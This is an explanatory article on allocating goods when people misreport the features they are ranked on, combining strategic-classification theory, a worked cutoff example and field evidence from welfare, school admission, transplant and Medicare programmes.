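# Allocating resources when participants misreport their features

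## The planner, the participants and a simple example

Some goods are not allocated by price. Public schools assign seats by home address or grades, housing agencies rank applicants by household income, and transplant systems order their waiting lists by medical urgency. Each organisation wants the good to reach certain people but usually cannot observe need or promise directly, so it relies on recorded characteristics. The people it ranks can often change the record. A family can register at a different address, and a doctor can overstate how ill a patient is. The problem is to choose a rule for allocating the good when announcing the rule will change the data.

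The *planner* is whoever announces the rule and wants the good to reach the right people. A *participant* is a person or organisation that receives a score under the rule and would like a better one. *Features* (or covariates, in statistics) are the recorded characteristics that the rule uses, such as income, a diagnosis or a test result. Many systems combine the features into one number, the score.

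Many planners allocate goods without prices. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, give two reasons for this. Institutions may rule prices out, or selecting people by their willingness to pay may pick the wrong ones. According to earlier theory that they cite, a planner does best without money if the people the planner most wants to reach tend to be the least willing to pay.

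### The order of moves

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys the computer-science work on this problem and describes the usual sequence, which is given below in the terms used above.

1. Each participant starts with a *natural score*, the score they get if they leave the record alone. The planner may know how natural scores are distributed in the population, but not which participant has which.
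2. The planner announces a rule that fixes, for every possible score, the chance of receiving the good.
3. Participants study the rule and decide what to report.
4. The planner sees only the *reported score* and hands out the good as announced.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side publicly commits to a strategy and the other then responds. When people know the rule before they prepare their data, the planner should pick the rule that does best after they have responded. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of tax returns, credit applications and spam. Some earlier work on spam filters and similar problems assumed that both sides move at the same time, or that the game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. The zero-sum assumption fits admissions badly, since a college and a good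 applicant both gain when the college admits her.

*Faking* means changing a feature or a score, at a cost, without changing what it is meant to measure. The *faking cost*, written c(t|s), is what a participant with natural score s loses by reporting t. Perez-Richet and Skreta let it include the technical expense, the discomfort of lying and the expected penalty. If a prize is worth 1 and a participant who reports t wins it with probability α(t), their expected payoff is α(t) − c(t|s). The *best response* is the report that maximizes this payoff. An honest report has no faking cost, so a participant fakes only when doing so raises their chance of a prize by more than the faking cost. A rule is *falsification-proof* if no participant gains by faking, whatever their natural score.

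The results of these models depend mostly on the cost function, and researchers have mostly used two forms. In one, the cost of misreporting is proportional to the distance between the true features and the reported ones. In the other, each state has its own cost, and the cost of misreporting is the difference between the two states' costs, so going from 50 books in the house to 100 costs the price of 50 more books. Participants may also differ in *gaming ability*, meaning how easily they can fake their features. Perez-Richet and Skreta define it as the inverse of a number that multiplies the cost function, so doubling a participant's gaming ability halves the cost of every fake.

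Most models also assume that participants know the full rule and that the planner knows the cost function. Podimata calls the first assumption "far from the truth", though useful for working out what a planner can achieve in the worst case. The second assumption is no more realistic, and Dong and colleagues do not make it.

### What counts as faking

A system can stop participants from gaining by misreporting their preferences and still let them gain by misreporting their features. Many school systems use a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each school provisionally keeps the highest-priority applicants it has room for, and the applicants it turns away try the next school on their list. No student can gain by listing schools in an untrue order, a property that economists call strategy-proofness. But in *Playing the System*, Bjerre-Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues (2023) prove that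 deferred acceptance is not "deception-proof", their term for a procedure in which no participant can gain by altering their own priority.

Their illustration has one school, one seat and two students who each value the seat at 1. With only one school, the students have no ranking of schools to misreport. The second student has the higher genuine priority, but the first can move ahead of her, for instance by changing address, at a cost γ below 1. The first student does so and takes the seat, and the students' total welfare falls from 1 to 1 − γ. Zednik observes in *Strategic Residential Location Choice* (2025) that most school-choice procedures, in theory and in practice, assume that schools rank students by characteristics nobody can manipulate.

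Faking also differs from real improvement. Podimata separates causal features, which affect a person's qualification when changed, from proxy features, which do not. Studying harder makes an applicant a better student, but switching schools to rise in the class ranking does not. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) gives the example of a loan applicant who holds several credit cards, which can raise a credit score without making the applicant more creditworthy.

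Participants can misreport their features without committing fraud. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used the number of books to decide admissions, parents could lawfully fill an attic with unread books. The basic model treats every change of features as faking, which describes these parents fairly well but poorly describes a student who studies harder.

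### A running example

Suppose natural scores s are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a prize is worth 1 to every participant. Keeping a prize is worth 0.6 to the planner, so giving it to someone with natural score s yields a gain of s − 0.6. The planner therefore benefits only from rewarding people whose natural scores are above 0.6. Raising a reported score costs 4 per unit, so the faking cost of a report t above s is 4(t − s). There are enough prizes for everybody. This is a special case of Perez-Richet and Skreta's model.

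The planner cares about *allocative surplus*, which is the total value to it of the people who receive the good, minus the value of keeping the good. All totals are per head of the population. If the planner didn't know individual scores, it would keep the prizes, because the average score is 0.5 and giving everyone a prize would lose 0.1 per head.

If everyone reports honestly, the best rule, called the *naive rule*, is a cutoff at 0.6. It rewards 40% of people, who are worth 0.2 each on average, so the surplus is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

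Suppose the planner announces the cutoff. Passing adds 1 to a participant's payoff and each unit of faked score subtracts 4, so nobody will fake by more than 0.25. A participant at 0.5 loses 0.4 by faking enough to reach the cutoff, for a net gain of 0.6. One at 0.36 loses 0.96 and gains only 0.04. One at 0.3 would lose 1.2, so does not fake. Everyone above 0.35 therefore passes. Those who pass only by faking make up a quarter of the population, and the planner loses an average of 0.125 on each, so the surplus falls by 0.03125 to 0.04875.

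| Cutoff at 0.6 | Honest reports | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest natural score that wins a prize | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Share of people receiving a prize | 40% | 65% |
| Share of decisions that are correct | 100% | 75% |
| Total spent on faking | 0 | 0.125 |
| Allocative surplus | 0.08 | 0.04875 |

The damage depends heavily on gaming ability. If faking cost 2.5 per unit instead of 4, everyone above 0.2 would pass, the average recipient would have a natural score of exactly 0.6, and the surplus would be zero. At any lower cost the planner would do better to give out no prizes than to use the naive rule. (The example keeps the cost at 4 from here on.)

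### Older statements of the difficulty

The announcement has also changed what a score means. Under honest reporting, the planner broke even on someone with a score of 0.6. Now a quarter of the population has a score of exactly 0.6, because participants who fake have no reason to raise their scores more than they need to. Their natural scores average 0.475. This is a small instance of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

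Hardt and colleagues read the law as implying that a classifier's accuracy vanishes once the public can inspect it. Taken literally, that is too strong for this example, where the score still brings the planner about 61% of the surplus it brought under honest reporting, and reports below 0.35 and above 0.6 remain truthful. The law implies that the score becomes less useful, but one needs the faking cost to work out by how much.

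The American economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976 that comes closer to a method. Forecasters at the time predicted the effects of new policies from relationships in past data, such as the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Lucas objected that those relationships reflected decisions people had made under the old policy, and that people would decide differently under a new one. To forecast the effect of a change, one has to model what stays the same when policy changes, chiefly what people want and what their options cost them. In the example these are the prize value of 1 and the faking cost of 4 per unit. A planner who knows both can calculate the response to any cutoff before announcing it, which is impossible from old honest scores alone.

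Besides knowing how participants will respond, the planner needs *commitment*, which means announcing a rule first and sticking to it even when the reports make another rule look better. Once the reports are in, the planner can see that accepting people who reported exactly 0.6 loses it 0.125 each on average, so it would like to turn them away. Participants who expected this would report slightly more than 0.6 instead, and the planner would then be tempted to turn them away too.

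In their slides *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik contrast a committed rule with a "fixed point" rule, which is optimal for the data it produces. A planner might reach a fixed point by repeatedly refitting its rule to new reports, but it would generally do better by committing to a rule. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2022) show that in their framework the data become less informative as decisions depend on them more heavily, so the planner should commit to using the data less than it will later want to.

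### Two literatures, two objectives

Computer scientists call the subject strategic classification, or sometimes incentive-aware machine learning. Hardt and colleagues gave it its standard form, in which a player named Jury publishes a classifier (a rule that sorts cases into accept and reject) and a player named Contestant may alter his features before Jury sees them. Jury's payoff is accuracy, the probability that the decision on the altered features matches the correct decision on the original ones. Rejection is coded as −1 and acceptance as +1, so Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance and will alter his features to do so if the cost is below 2. In the running example the corresponding limit is 1. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a paper on behaviourally realistic participants, still starts from the Stackelberg game and the accuracy objective.

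Economists study the same problem in mechanism design, the study of rules for people who hold private information, and call it costly misreporting or costly falsification. Standard mechanism design assumes that lying is free. The planner then loses nothing by considering only rules that make honesty optimal, a result called the revelation principle. When lying is costly, requiring honesty can reduce the surplus the planner can achieve. Perez-Richet and Skreta therefore have their planner maximise a weighted sum: allocative surplus, plus the participants' welfare (their prizes minus what they spend on faking), minus the harm that faking does to everyone else.

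How the naive cutoff is judged depends on the objective. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, with a prize for someone at 0.36 counted as the same mistake as one for someone at 0.59. The planner's surplus falls by 0.24 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Neither measure includes the 0.125 that participants spend on faking. Adding participants' welfare to the objective includes both that spending and the extra prizes. Participants as a group gain, with 0.65 − 0.125 = 0.525 against 0.40 under honest reporting, but only because the example has prizes for everyone who passes. Under a *capacity constraint*, a fixed number or share of places, each successful faker takes a place from somebody else, as the first student did with the single school seat.

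## Evidence that people change the features they are ranked on

In the running example, everyone who gains by faking fakes just enough to reach the cutoff. The field evidence is more mixed. Researchers have found large numbers of altered records in welfare, school and health programmes, but often an official, a doctor or an insurer had altered them, rather than the person they described. Other researchers looked for distortion and found little.

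### Colombia's poverty index

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods, for a "Census of the Poor" known as SISBEN. A computer program turned the answers to about 24 questions into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. For example, a cement floor added 3.7 points and a dirt floor added none. Urban families with 47 points or fewer qualified for subsidised health insurance, so faking meant lowering the score.

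Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, study scores covering about 18 million people, from before and after local officials learned the scoring formula. The national planning agency sent officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet some time after July 1997. Until then, the distribution of scores had no consistent jump at the eligibility line of 47. From 1998, far more families scored just below the line than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003.

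Before local politicians had the formula, they seem to have used the census interviews themselves to win votes. Many residents believed that being interviewed was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose before mayoral elections, most visibly in 1997. This was strategic but not necessarily corrupt. Once people understood that they needed a low score, interviews alone won fewer votes.

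To find out how the scores were changed, Camacho and Conover recalculated each one from the recorded answers. The results mostly matched the recorded scores, so few officials can have overwritten the final number, and somebody had changed the answers instead. Camacho and Conover then looked for families interviewed in the same municipality and month whose component scores were identical. In the places and months where such matches were most common, they involved about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the respondents in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk, which households could hardly have arranged themselves.

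Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that officials changed the scores of three million people, about a third of the number who should have qualified. They put the cost at around 7% of the country's health and social security budget.

Camacho and Conover attribute the faking to local politicians, who gain votes but risk exposure. Two comparisons fit this account. In the six months before an election, the jump at 47 was 0.18 standard deviations larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral race was one standard deviation closer. Outside election periods, closeness made no difference. The jump was smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or more newspaper readers, where exposure was presumably more likely. But the difference was only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, and these municipalities may differ in other ways.

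The jump appeared almost as soon as officials had the formula, which supports the assumption that participants respond to a rule they know. The 45,000 scores of 31 are harder to explain with the usual cost functions. If every point took effort to fake, an official would stop at 47 instead of going 16 points lower. Copying one finished questionnaire thousands of times probably takes about the same effort whatever score it gives, so the effort is closer to a fixed amount per batch than to an amount per point.

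### What bunching can and cannot prove

Economists call a pile-up of scores on the favourable side of a cutoff *bunching*. In the running example, scores pile up at 0.6 and none fall between 0.35 and 0.6. An outsider who saw only the scores but knew the prize's value could divide that value by the width of the gap to get the faking cost per unit. Real data are never this clean, because some people cannot or will not fake.

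Bunching is evidence of faking only if the scores would have been smooth without it. Camacho and Conover therefore tested several innocent explanations:

- The formula might produce more scores below 47 than above it by simple arithmetic. They counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47 or anywhere else.
- Colombia had a recession in 1999, which could have made more families poor. But scores calculated from household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, where respondents had nothing to gain, were smooth around the cutoff.
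- Officials might have become better at finding the poor. The mix of rich and poor neighbourhoods they visited stayed roughly constant, and better targeting would in any case move the whole distribution to the left without creating a cliff at one number.

Other programmes need other checks to tell misreporting from real changes in behaviour. A family that works fewer hours to stay under an income limit also adds to the bunching, but it reports its income truthfully.

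Even solid evidence of bunching does not show who falsified the scores. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found sizable bunching at a benefit threshold in a national welfare programme in Georgia, in the Caucasus, where the households themselves were responsible. A chart of the scores could look the same in both countries, but a remedy aimed at households would have done little about manipulation by Colombian mayors. The case for official involvement in Colombia starts with the jump at 47 but rests on the duplicated questionnaires and the election results.

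Bunching also does not measure the harm. Some families just under the line belong there, and the distribution does not show which ones. Camacho and Conover concede that if the families whose scores fell were truly in need, the manipulation may have raised welfare. Settling that would require a measure of need that nobody had a reason to distort.

The absence of bunching is even weaker evidence that people are not manipulating their scores. People who overshoot the threshold when they fake their scores, as in the municipality with all the 31s, do not bunch at it. If payments rise smoothly with the score, there is no threshold to bunch at. In school admissions, the effective cutoff depends on who else applies, so families cannot aim for it exactly. Studies of programmes without a fixed threshold mostly compare behaviour before and after a change of rules.

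Bunching also makes a programme harder to evaluate. Regression discontinuity, a common method, compares people just on either side of a cutoff and treats them as otherwise alike. If those with a friendly mayor have moved to one side, the comparison mixes the effect of political connections with the effect of health insurance.

### False addresses in Danish school admissions

In 2012 Denmark began to rank applicants to oversubscribed high schools by their travel time from home. The previous instructions were so vague that families could not predict their priority. Under the new ones, students could improve their priority by registering at an address nearer the school, which took a few minutes online.

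Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, whose proof about deferred acceptance is discussed above, used this reform as a test. Danish high schools instead use immediate acceptance, which tries to fill each school from the applicants who ranked it first. The study followed 147,903 applicants from 2009 to 2017 and recorded who changed address between 1 October and the application deadline of 1 March. The treated group was the quarter of municipalities with the most competition for places, where a closer address was worth having. The other municipalities were the control group.

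After the reform, the share of students who moved without the rest of their household rose by 0.6 percentage points more in the treated group than in the control group. This roughly doubled the normal rate of about 0.6%. Moves with other family members did not increase. Most of the extra moves came in the last month before the deadline, and about half were to an address where a relative already lived. The same comparison showed no effect for students two years away from high school.

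Most of the extra moves evidently took place only on paper, although some of these teenagers might really have gone to live with a grandmother. In a second reform in 2018, Copenhagen began to require evidence, such as a lease or proof of moving expenses, before registering a minor's move without a parent. These moves then fell by 0.8 percentage points in and around the city relative to the control group, roughly cancelling the earlier increase. The new requirement may also have put off a few genuine movers.

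The increase in address changes was 0.9 points among students whose parents earned more than the local median and 0.3 points among the rest. It reached 1.9 points among the 20% of students who lived farthest from their first-choice school. At some popular schools, more than one student in ten appears to have changed address to gain admission.

To see who lost out, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues estimated the share of moves that were strategic in several groups. The share was about 70% for sons of richer, better-educated parents and 6% for sons of poorer, less-educated ones. They then ran 150 simulations, each time randomly labelling movers as strategic in these proportions. On average, 26% of the students who missed their first choice had a better genuine claim to a place than at least one strategic mover who got in, with a range of 18% to 33%.

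The paper's abstract goes further and states that more than 25% would have won a place without the faking. The calculation does not support that, because several rejected students can have a better claim than the same faker, who occupies only one seat. The researchers point this out later in the paper.

They therefore also reran the whole admission process with the strategic movers back at their old addresses. The students who then got into a school they preferred had new classmates whose earlier grades were 0.19 standard deviations higher.

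| Effect of removing false addresses | Average parental income |
|---|---|
| Students who get a school they ranked higher | $58,280 |
| Students who get a school they ranked lower | $62,570 |
| Students who are unaffected | $52,080 |

These incomes complicate the claim that faking hurts the poor. The displaced students came from less affluent families than the students who took their places, but from more affluent families than the typical applicant. Popular schools attract well-off applicants, and much of the competition was among them.

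Registering a false address can lead to a fine, and it affects taxes and benefits because every public office uses the same register. The student also needs an address to register at. In surveys of applicants in 2020 and 2021, about 13% had considered changing their address to improve their chances, and about 4% had changed address in the three months before the deadline. Among those who had considered it, the most common reason against was confidence that they would be admitted anyway (32%), followed by fear of getting caught (22%) and having nowhere to go (16%). These figures are rough because only 15% to 20% of applicants answered the surveys.

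This is good evidence that gaming ability differs between participants and tends to rise with income. The evidence fits less well with the assumption that the cost of faking is proportional to distance. Registering at an uncle's flat takes the same effort whether he lives two kilometres away or twenty, and a student with no uncle near the school may not be able to do it at all. The assumption that participants know the full rule also looks doubtful. In the 2020 survey, about two-thirds knew how schools ranked applicants, but only a third understood that a student rejected by their first choice would have a lower chance at their second.

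### Doctors and transplant waiting lists

Doctors have a duty to their own patients, and can often raise a patient's priority for an organ. OPTN's *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* (2018), an ethics paper from the network that oversees organ allocation in the United States, describes how doctors did this for patients waiting for hearts. The most urgent category was meant for people expected to live for less than a week, but eligibility depended largely on how intensively a doctor was treating them. One qualifying treatment combined a continuous drug infusion with a catheter in the artery to the lungs. Use of these catheters rose quickly after they began to count towards priority, although they cause too many complications for routine use. By 2018, some patients in the top category were waiting six to twelve months for a heart.

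The record in such a case is accurate because the patient does have the catheter. Like the attic full of unread books, the catheter is a real change that gives the planner no information about what they want to know. But the doctor decides and the patient bears the medical risk, whereas in the basic model a single participant weighs the prize against the drawbacks of changing the feature. OPTN adds that no study has measured how common the practice is, so the evidence for hearts is largely clinicians' editorials and trends in treatment.

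The evidence for livers is stronger. Until March 2002, American patients in intensive care ranked higher on the waiting list for livers. Federal and state authorities alleged that three Chicago hospitals had falsely reported patients as critically ill in the 1990s to get them to the top of the list. The hospitals denied wrongdoing but paid financial penalties. Snyder (2009), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, used the end of the intensive-care rule to look for the same behaviour nationwide. The use of intensive care fell after the reform, and it fell most in areas where several transplant centres competed for the same organs. The reform should have made no difference if doctors had been using intensive care for medical reasons alone.

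Yet Snyder found no evidence that livers had gone to the wrong people. In the abstract of the published version, quoted on the blog Bakadesuyo, he suggests that centres with many competitors manipulated the list to make sure the sickest patients received a liver. Alternatively, all the centres in a crowded market may have exaggerated by similar amounts, which would have barely changed the order of patients. In either case, a planner who judged the rule only by who received the organs would have missed that hospitals were filling intensive-care beds with people who did not need them.

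In Germany, prosecutors charged doctors with exaggerating how ill their liver patients were. OPTN reports multiple convictions, but at least one prominent trial did not end in conviction. According to *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*, by the German bioethics reference centre DRZE, the court openly disapproved of the doctor's conduct but held that it had not been punishable at the time. Prosecutors, who had asked for eight years in prison, appealed. If the court was right, the expected criminal penalty for such conduct had been close to zero.

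The scandal may also have reduced the number of organs available. Perez-Richet and Skreta report that donations fell by 20% to 40%, citing Bolton (2018), *Manipulation of the Waitlist Priority of the Organ Allocation System*, which is the draft of OPTN's paper. OPTN's final version takes the range from a 2013 article by D. Shaw. Naharnet's *Organ Donations Fall in Germany After Scandal* reports a smaller national drop of almost 13% in one year, based on figures from the foundation that coordinates donation. These estimates may cover different periods or places. None has a comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the fall the scandal caused, although the foundation blamed it. If the scandal did reduce donations, that matters for the theory because the capacity constraint was not fixed, and faking left fewer organs for everyone, including honest patients at honest hospitals.

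### Insurers paid by diagnosis

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older people. In its private version, Medicare Advantage, the government pays insurers a fixed amount to cover each person who enrols. To stop insurers from avoiding ill people, the government adjusts each payment by a risk score. The score starts from characteristics such as age and sex, then adds a set amount for each diagnosis group that applies to the patient. The government therefore pays more for a patient with heart failure and diabetes than for a healthy patient of the same age.

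*Upcoding* means reporting more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than the insurer would report if diagnoses did not affect its payment. It ranges from inventing conditions to searching diligently for real ones that nobody is treating. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) explains that insurers pay contractors to go through patients' charts for additional diagnosis codes. The contractors' fees are part of the faking cost. The insurer keeps the extra payment, and the patient may never know that the chart has changed.

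*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimates that the same person's risk score is 6% to 16% higher in a private Medicare plan than in traditional Medicare. Risk scores have no cutoff at which to look for bunching, and comparing average scores in private and traditional Medicare could mislead because healthier people may prefer one of them. Geruso and Layton instead used the rapid growth of private enrolment after 2006 to see how the average score of everyone on Medicare in a local area changed as more people joined private plans. Suppose 100 people have an average score of 1, and 20 of them switch to private plans. Switching does not make anyone sicker, so if the average for all 100 rises to 1.02, the extra 2 points in total must come from the 20 who switched, at 0.1 each.

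Exaggeration may not explain all of that difference. Most payments to doctors in traditional Medicare do not depend on diagnoses, so doctors there have little reason to record every one. The government estimates the value of each diagnosis from traditional Medicare data, then applies it to records that insurers have a strong incentive to fill with diagnoses. This naive rule overpays insurers even if every added diagnosis is true.

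Kaur and colleagues cite a projection by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, that upcoding would add $40 billion to public spending in 2025, with no clear benefit to patients.

Medicare Advantage supports the assumption of a calculating participant better than the other cases do. Insurers have staff who study the formula, and they can spread the cost of reviewing charts over many patients. But they still depend on doctors to make the diagnoses. Geruso and Layton found that coding was more intense where insurers and medical practices were more closely integrated, which suggests that an insurer's ability to game the formula depends partly on its control over the people who write the medical records.

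### Where distortion was small or went both ways

The best experiment on whether people fake self-reported information found little lasting effect. However, *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) cites a 2005 report by a US government audit office that describes public housing applicants who understated their income and hid assets.

Like Colombia, Indonesia chooses aid recipients using a census of household possessions. *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment, run with the government, that added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to the census in randomly chosen provinces. The census covered 25 million households. In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions than households elsewhere, but the difference later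 faded. Television sales did not fall, and neither did actual ownership of SIM cards.

So some people probably hid a television from an interviewer for a while, but there was no sign that they went without one. This is what we would expect if people weigh what they give up against what they might gain. Denying that one owns a television takes little effort, while giving it up means losing something a family enjoys every evening for an uncertain chance of a benefit. The result is compatible with the Colombian one, since a household learns much less from a new question on a form than Colombian officials learned from the full formula. It is evidence against the fear that people will stay visibly poor in order to qualify.

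*Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program* (Martinelli and Parker, 2009) compares what applicants to a Mexican anti-poverty programme said about their possessions and housing with what was found on a later home visit. Understatement was widespread. For a few items, it was also common for applicants to claim something they did not have, even though this reduced their chance of help. Martinelli and Parker attribute this overstatement to embarrassment, and estimate that the embarrassment of lacking an item grows in proportion to the share of households that own it.

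Applicants still responded to incentives, understating more and overstating less where the benefits were larger. The overstating is a problem for the standard model, which assumes that applicants lose nothing by reporting honestly. Someone ashamed of having no toilet finds it harder to admit this than to lie, so a planner who takes the answers at face value will turn away some of the people the programme is for.

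## Setting a cutoff that anticipates faking

A planner who knows what faking costs can raise the cutoff to account for it. In the running example, faking costs 4 per unit, so nobody will raise a score by more than 0.25, and the planner can reward exactly the people above 0.6 by announcing a cutoff of 0.85. Reaching that cutoff would cost a participant at 0.6 the full value of the prize, so that participant is just willing to fake, while anyone lower would lose by trying. The surplus returns to 0.08, the same as under honest reporting.

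People still fake, though, because everyone between 0.6 and 0.85 must now exaggerate to get a prize they would have won without exaggerating if nobody faked. They make up a quarter of the population and spend 0.5 each on average, or 0.125 per person across the whole population. Participants spent the same total under the cutoff of 0.6, but the people who spent it were those the planner did not want to reward.

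Participants' welfare falls from 0.525 to 0.4 − 0.125 = 0.275, so the planner gains 0.03125 at a cost to them of 0.25. If the planner gives their welfare a small weight w relative to its own surplus, the best cutoff is 0.85 − w. A weight of 0.1, for instance, brings it down to 0.75. (A lottery whose odds rise gradually with the score could stop the faking altogether, at some loss of surplus.)

The scale must also extend high enough for the planner to raise the cutoff. If faking cost less than 2.5 per unit, the planner would need a cutoff above 1, but scores can't exceed 1.

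### Why a single threshold can be enough

The example uses one score, but most planners use many features. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, a contestant with true features x reports the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y), where f is the classifier that Jury has published. Acceptance is worth 2 more to him than rejection, so he reports the acceptable y with the lowest c(x, y) if that value is below 2, and otherwise reports x.

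With dozens of features there are a vast number of possible classifiers. The search for the most accurate one becomes easy if the cost function is *separable*, meaning that it has the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. Here c₂(y) is the price of reporting y and c₁(x) is a credit for starting from x. The argument has three steps:

1. Everyone who fakes chooses the acceptable report with the lowest price, because a contestant's credit is the same wherever he goes.
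2. If that lowest price is p, a contestant gets in whenever his credit exceeds p − 2.
3. Two classifiers with the same p therefore let in the same people, however different they look on paper. Jury may as well accept every report priced at t or more, which leaves only t to choose.

To find t, the algorithm takes a sample of people whose true features and correct decisions Jury knows. For each person, it tries one threshold, about 2 above their credit. It counts the wrong decisions each threshold would cause and keeps the one with the fewest.

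This method works even when no efficient algorithm could learn the correct decision rule from honest data. Contestants' changes to their features blur the fine distinctions in such a rule, so Jury could not have enforced them anyway. But the method guarantees only that Jury gets close to the best accuracy possible against faking, which may be poor. If the features that are hard to fake have little to do with merit, a cutoff based on difficulty of faking will not select for merit either.

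Separability is a stronger assumption than it looks, because in the linear version only the total matters, so a contestant can offset a rise in one feature with a fall in another. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) object to a closely related assumption because a student cannot trade a worse extracurricular record for a higher score on the SAT, the American college admissions test.

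Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, rule out such trades and still get a simple answer. In their model, raising feature j costs αⱼ per unit, and lowering it earns no refund. The planner multiplies each feature by a weight wⱼ, adds up the results and accepts totals of at least b. Everyone who fakes then changes only the feature that adds most to the total for the money, and the planner can undo the effect by raising b by

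β × maxⱼ (wⱼ / αⱼ),

where β is the value of acceptance. The running example has one feature with a weight of 1, so the shift is 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. With many features, the one that is cheapest to exploit determines the shift for everybody, including people who would never have touched it.

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They used 15 features and assigned a cost to changing each. Removing a web link had a high cost because it defeats the purpose of a spam message, while adding words had a low cost. They then calculated how spammers would respond if the true costs differed from the assumed ones. The algorithm was more accurate than a standard linear classifier even when the assumed costs were well off and spammers could fake only a little. A hybrid that treated the standard classifier's score as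 another feature that is hard to fake often did better still.

This shows that the method can tolerate errors in the cost function. It is weak evidence about real spammers, since none took part, and Hardt and colleagues call their cost figures "rather arbitrary".

### Costs with no simple structure

Without separability, the planner's problem can be intractable. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal classifier for general costs is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. This holds even if Jury knows the correct decision for every member of the population and costs behave like ordinary distances.

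The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a population of contestants. The puzzle is a list of m clauses, each containing three statements such as "A is true" or "B is false". A solution is a choice of one statement from each clause such that no two chosen statements contradict each other. Every fake in this population costs either 1.5 or 2.5, so only those that cost 1.5 are worthwhile for a gain of 2.

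For each pair of clauses there is a group of deserving contestants. Jury can admit them only by accepting a profile that stands for two compatible statements, one from each clause. Undeserving contestants attached to those two statements can reach the same profile. Jury gains 2 units for each deserving group it admits and loses m − 1 − 1/m units for each statement whose undeserving contestants it admits. It has a net gain only if it admits every deserving group while using the same statement for a clause each time. It then gains m(m − 1) units and loses m(m − 1) − 1. A set of m compatible statements, one per clause, solves the 3SAT puzzle, so anyone who could always find the best classifier quickly could also solve 3SAT quickly.

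The result concerns the worst possible populations and a margin of error that shrinks as the population grows. In practice, a planner may still be able to come within a few percentage points of the best accuracy.

The population in the proof is a *manipulation graph*, the discrete version of the model. Each node is a possible set of features, and a link from one node to another means that a participant with the first set can change it to the second. Ahmadi and colleagues mostly study graphs in which each step offsets the full benefit of acceptance, so nobody takes more than one. The planner makes a mistake if a deserving participant can't reach an accepted node within one step, or if an undeserving participant can.

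Graphs suit cases like the Danish address changes, where a relative near the school provides the link.

Ahmadi and colleagues consider a planner who meets participants one at a time and learns after each decision whether it was right. Suppose one of N candidate rules is perfect. If nobody fakes, a simple algorithm finds it after at most about log N mistakes. If participants can fake by moving between linked nodes, the same algorithm may be wrong every time. For any deterministic method, there are cases that force at least Δ − 1 mistakes, where Δ is the largest number of links at any node. Roughly speaking, a participant seen at a node with many links could have come from many other nodes, so the planner learns little from each mistake.

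The cutoff of 0.85 makes no mistakes, yet a quarter of the population fakes, so counting only mistakes misses the faking. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, point out that an earlier algorithm can stop making mistakes while participants go on faking forever. They design alternatives that limit both mistakes and faking, and test them on data from a lending platform. Their guarantees assume a clear gap between the true features of the deserving and the undeserving. If the gap is wide enough, the planner can put the boundary where the deserving already pass and the undeserving are too far away to reach it by faking. The running example has no such gap, because natural scores are spread evenly on both sides of 0.6.

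### What the deserving pay

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define a rule's *social burden* as the average cost that a deserving person would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they actually incur it. The measure leaves out spending by undeserving people, partly because acceptance may not be good for them. Someone who gets a loan and defaults on it, for example, can end up worse off.

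They prove that any cutoff more accurate than the naive one also has a higher social burden. The naive cutoff lets in too many people once they respond to it, so the planner can gain accuracy only by raising it, which makes it harder to reach. The theorem assumes that becoming more likely to deserve acceptance always takes more work, and that looking worse takes none.

In the running example the deserving are the 40% of people above 0.6:

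| Cutoff | Lowest natural score that wins | Allocative surplus | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.04875 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.06875 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.1125 |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.3125 |

The last part of the move adds a lot of burden for little surplus. Lowering the cutoff from 0.85 to 0.75 gives up about 6% of the surplus and removes 64% of the burden. Milli and colleagues argue that most planners should choose something between the two extremes. They give the example of an aid organisation after a natural disaster, when victims can hardly be expected to work on their applications but the organisation must not waste supplies on people who don't need them.

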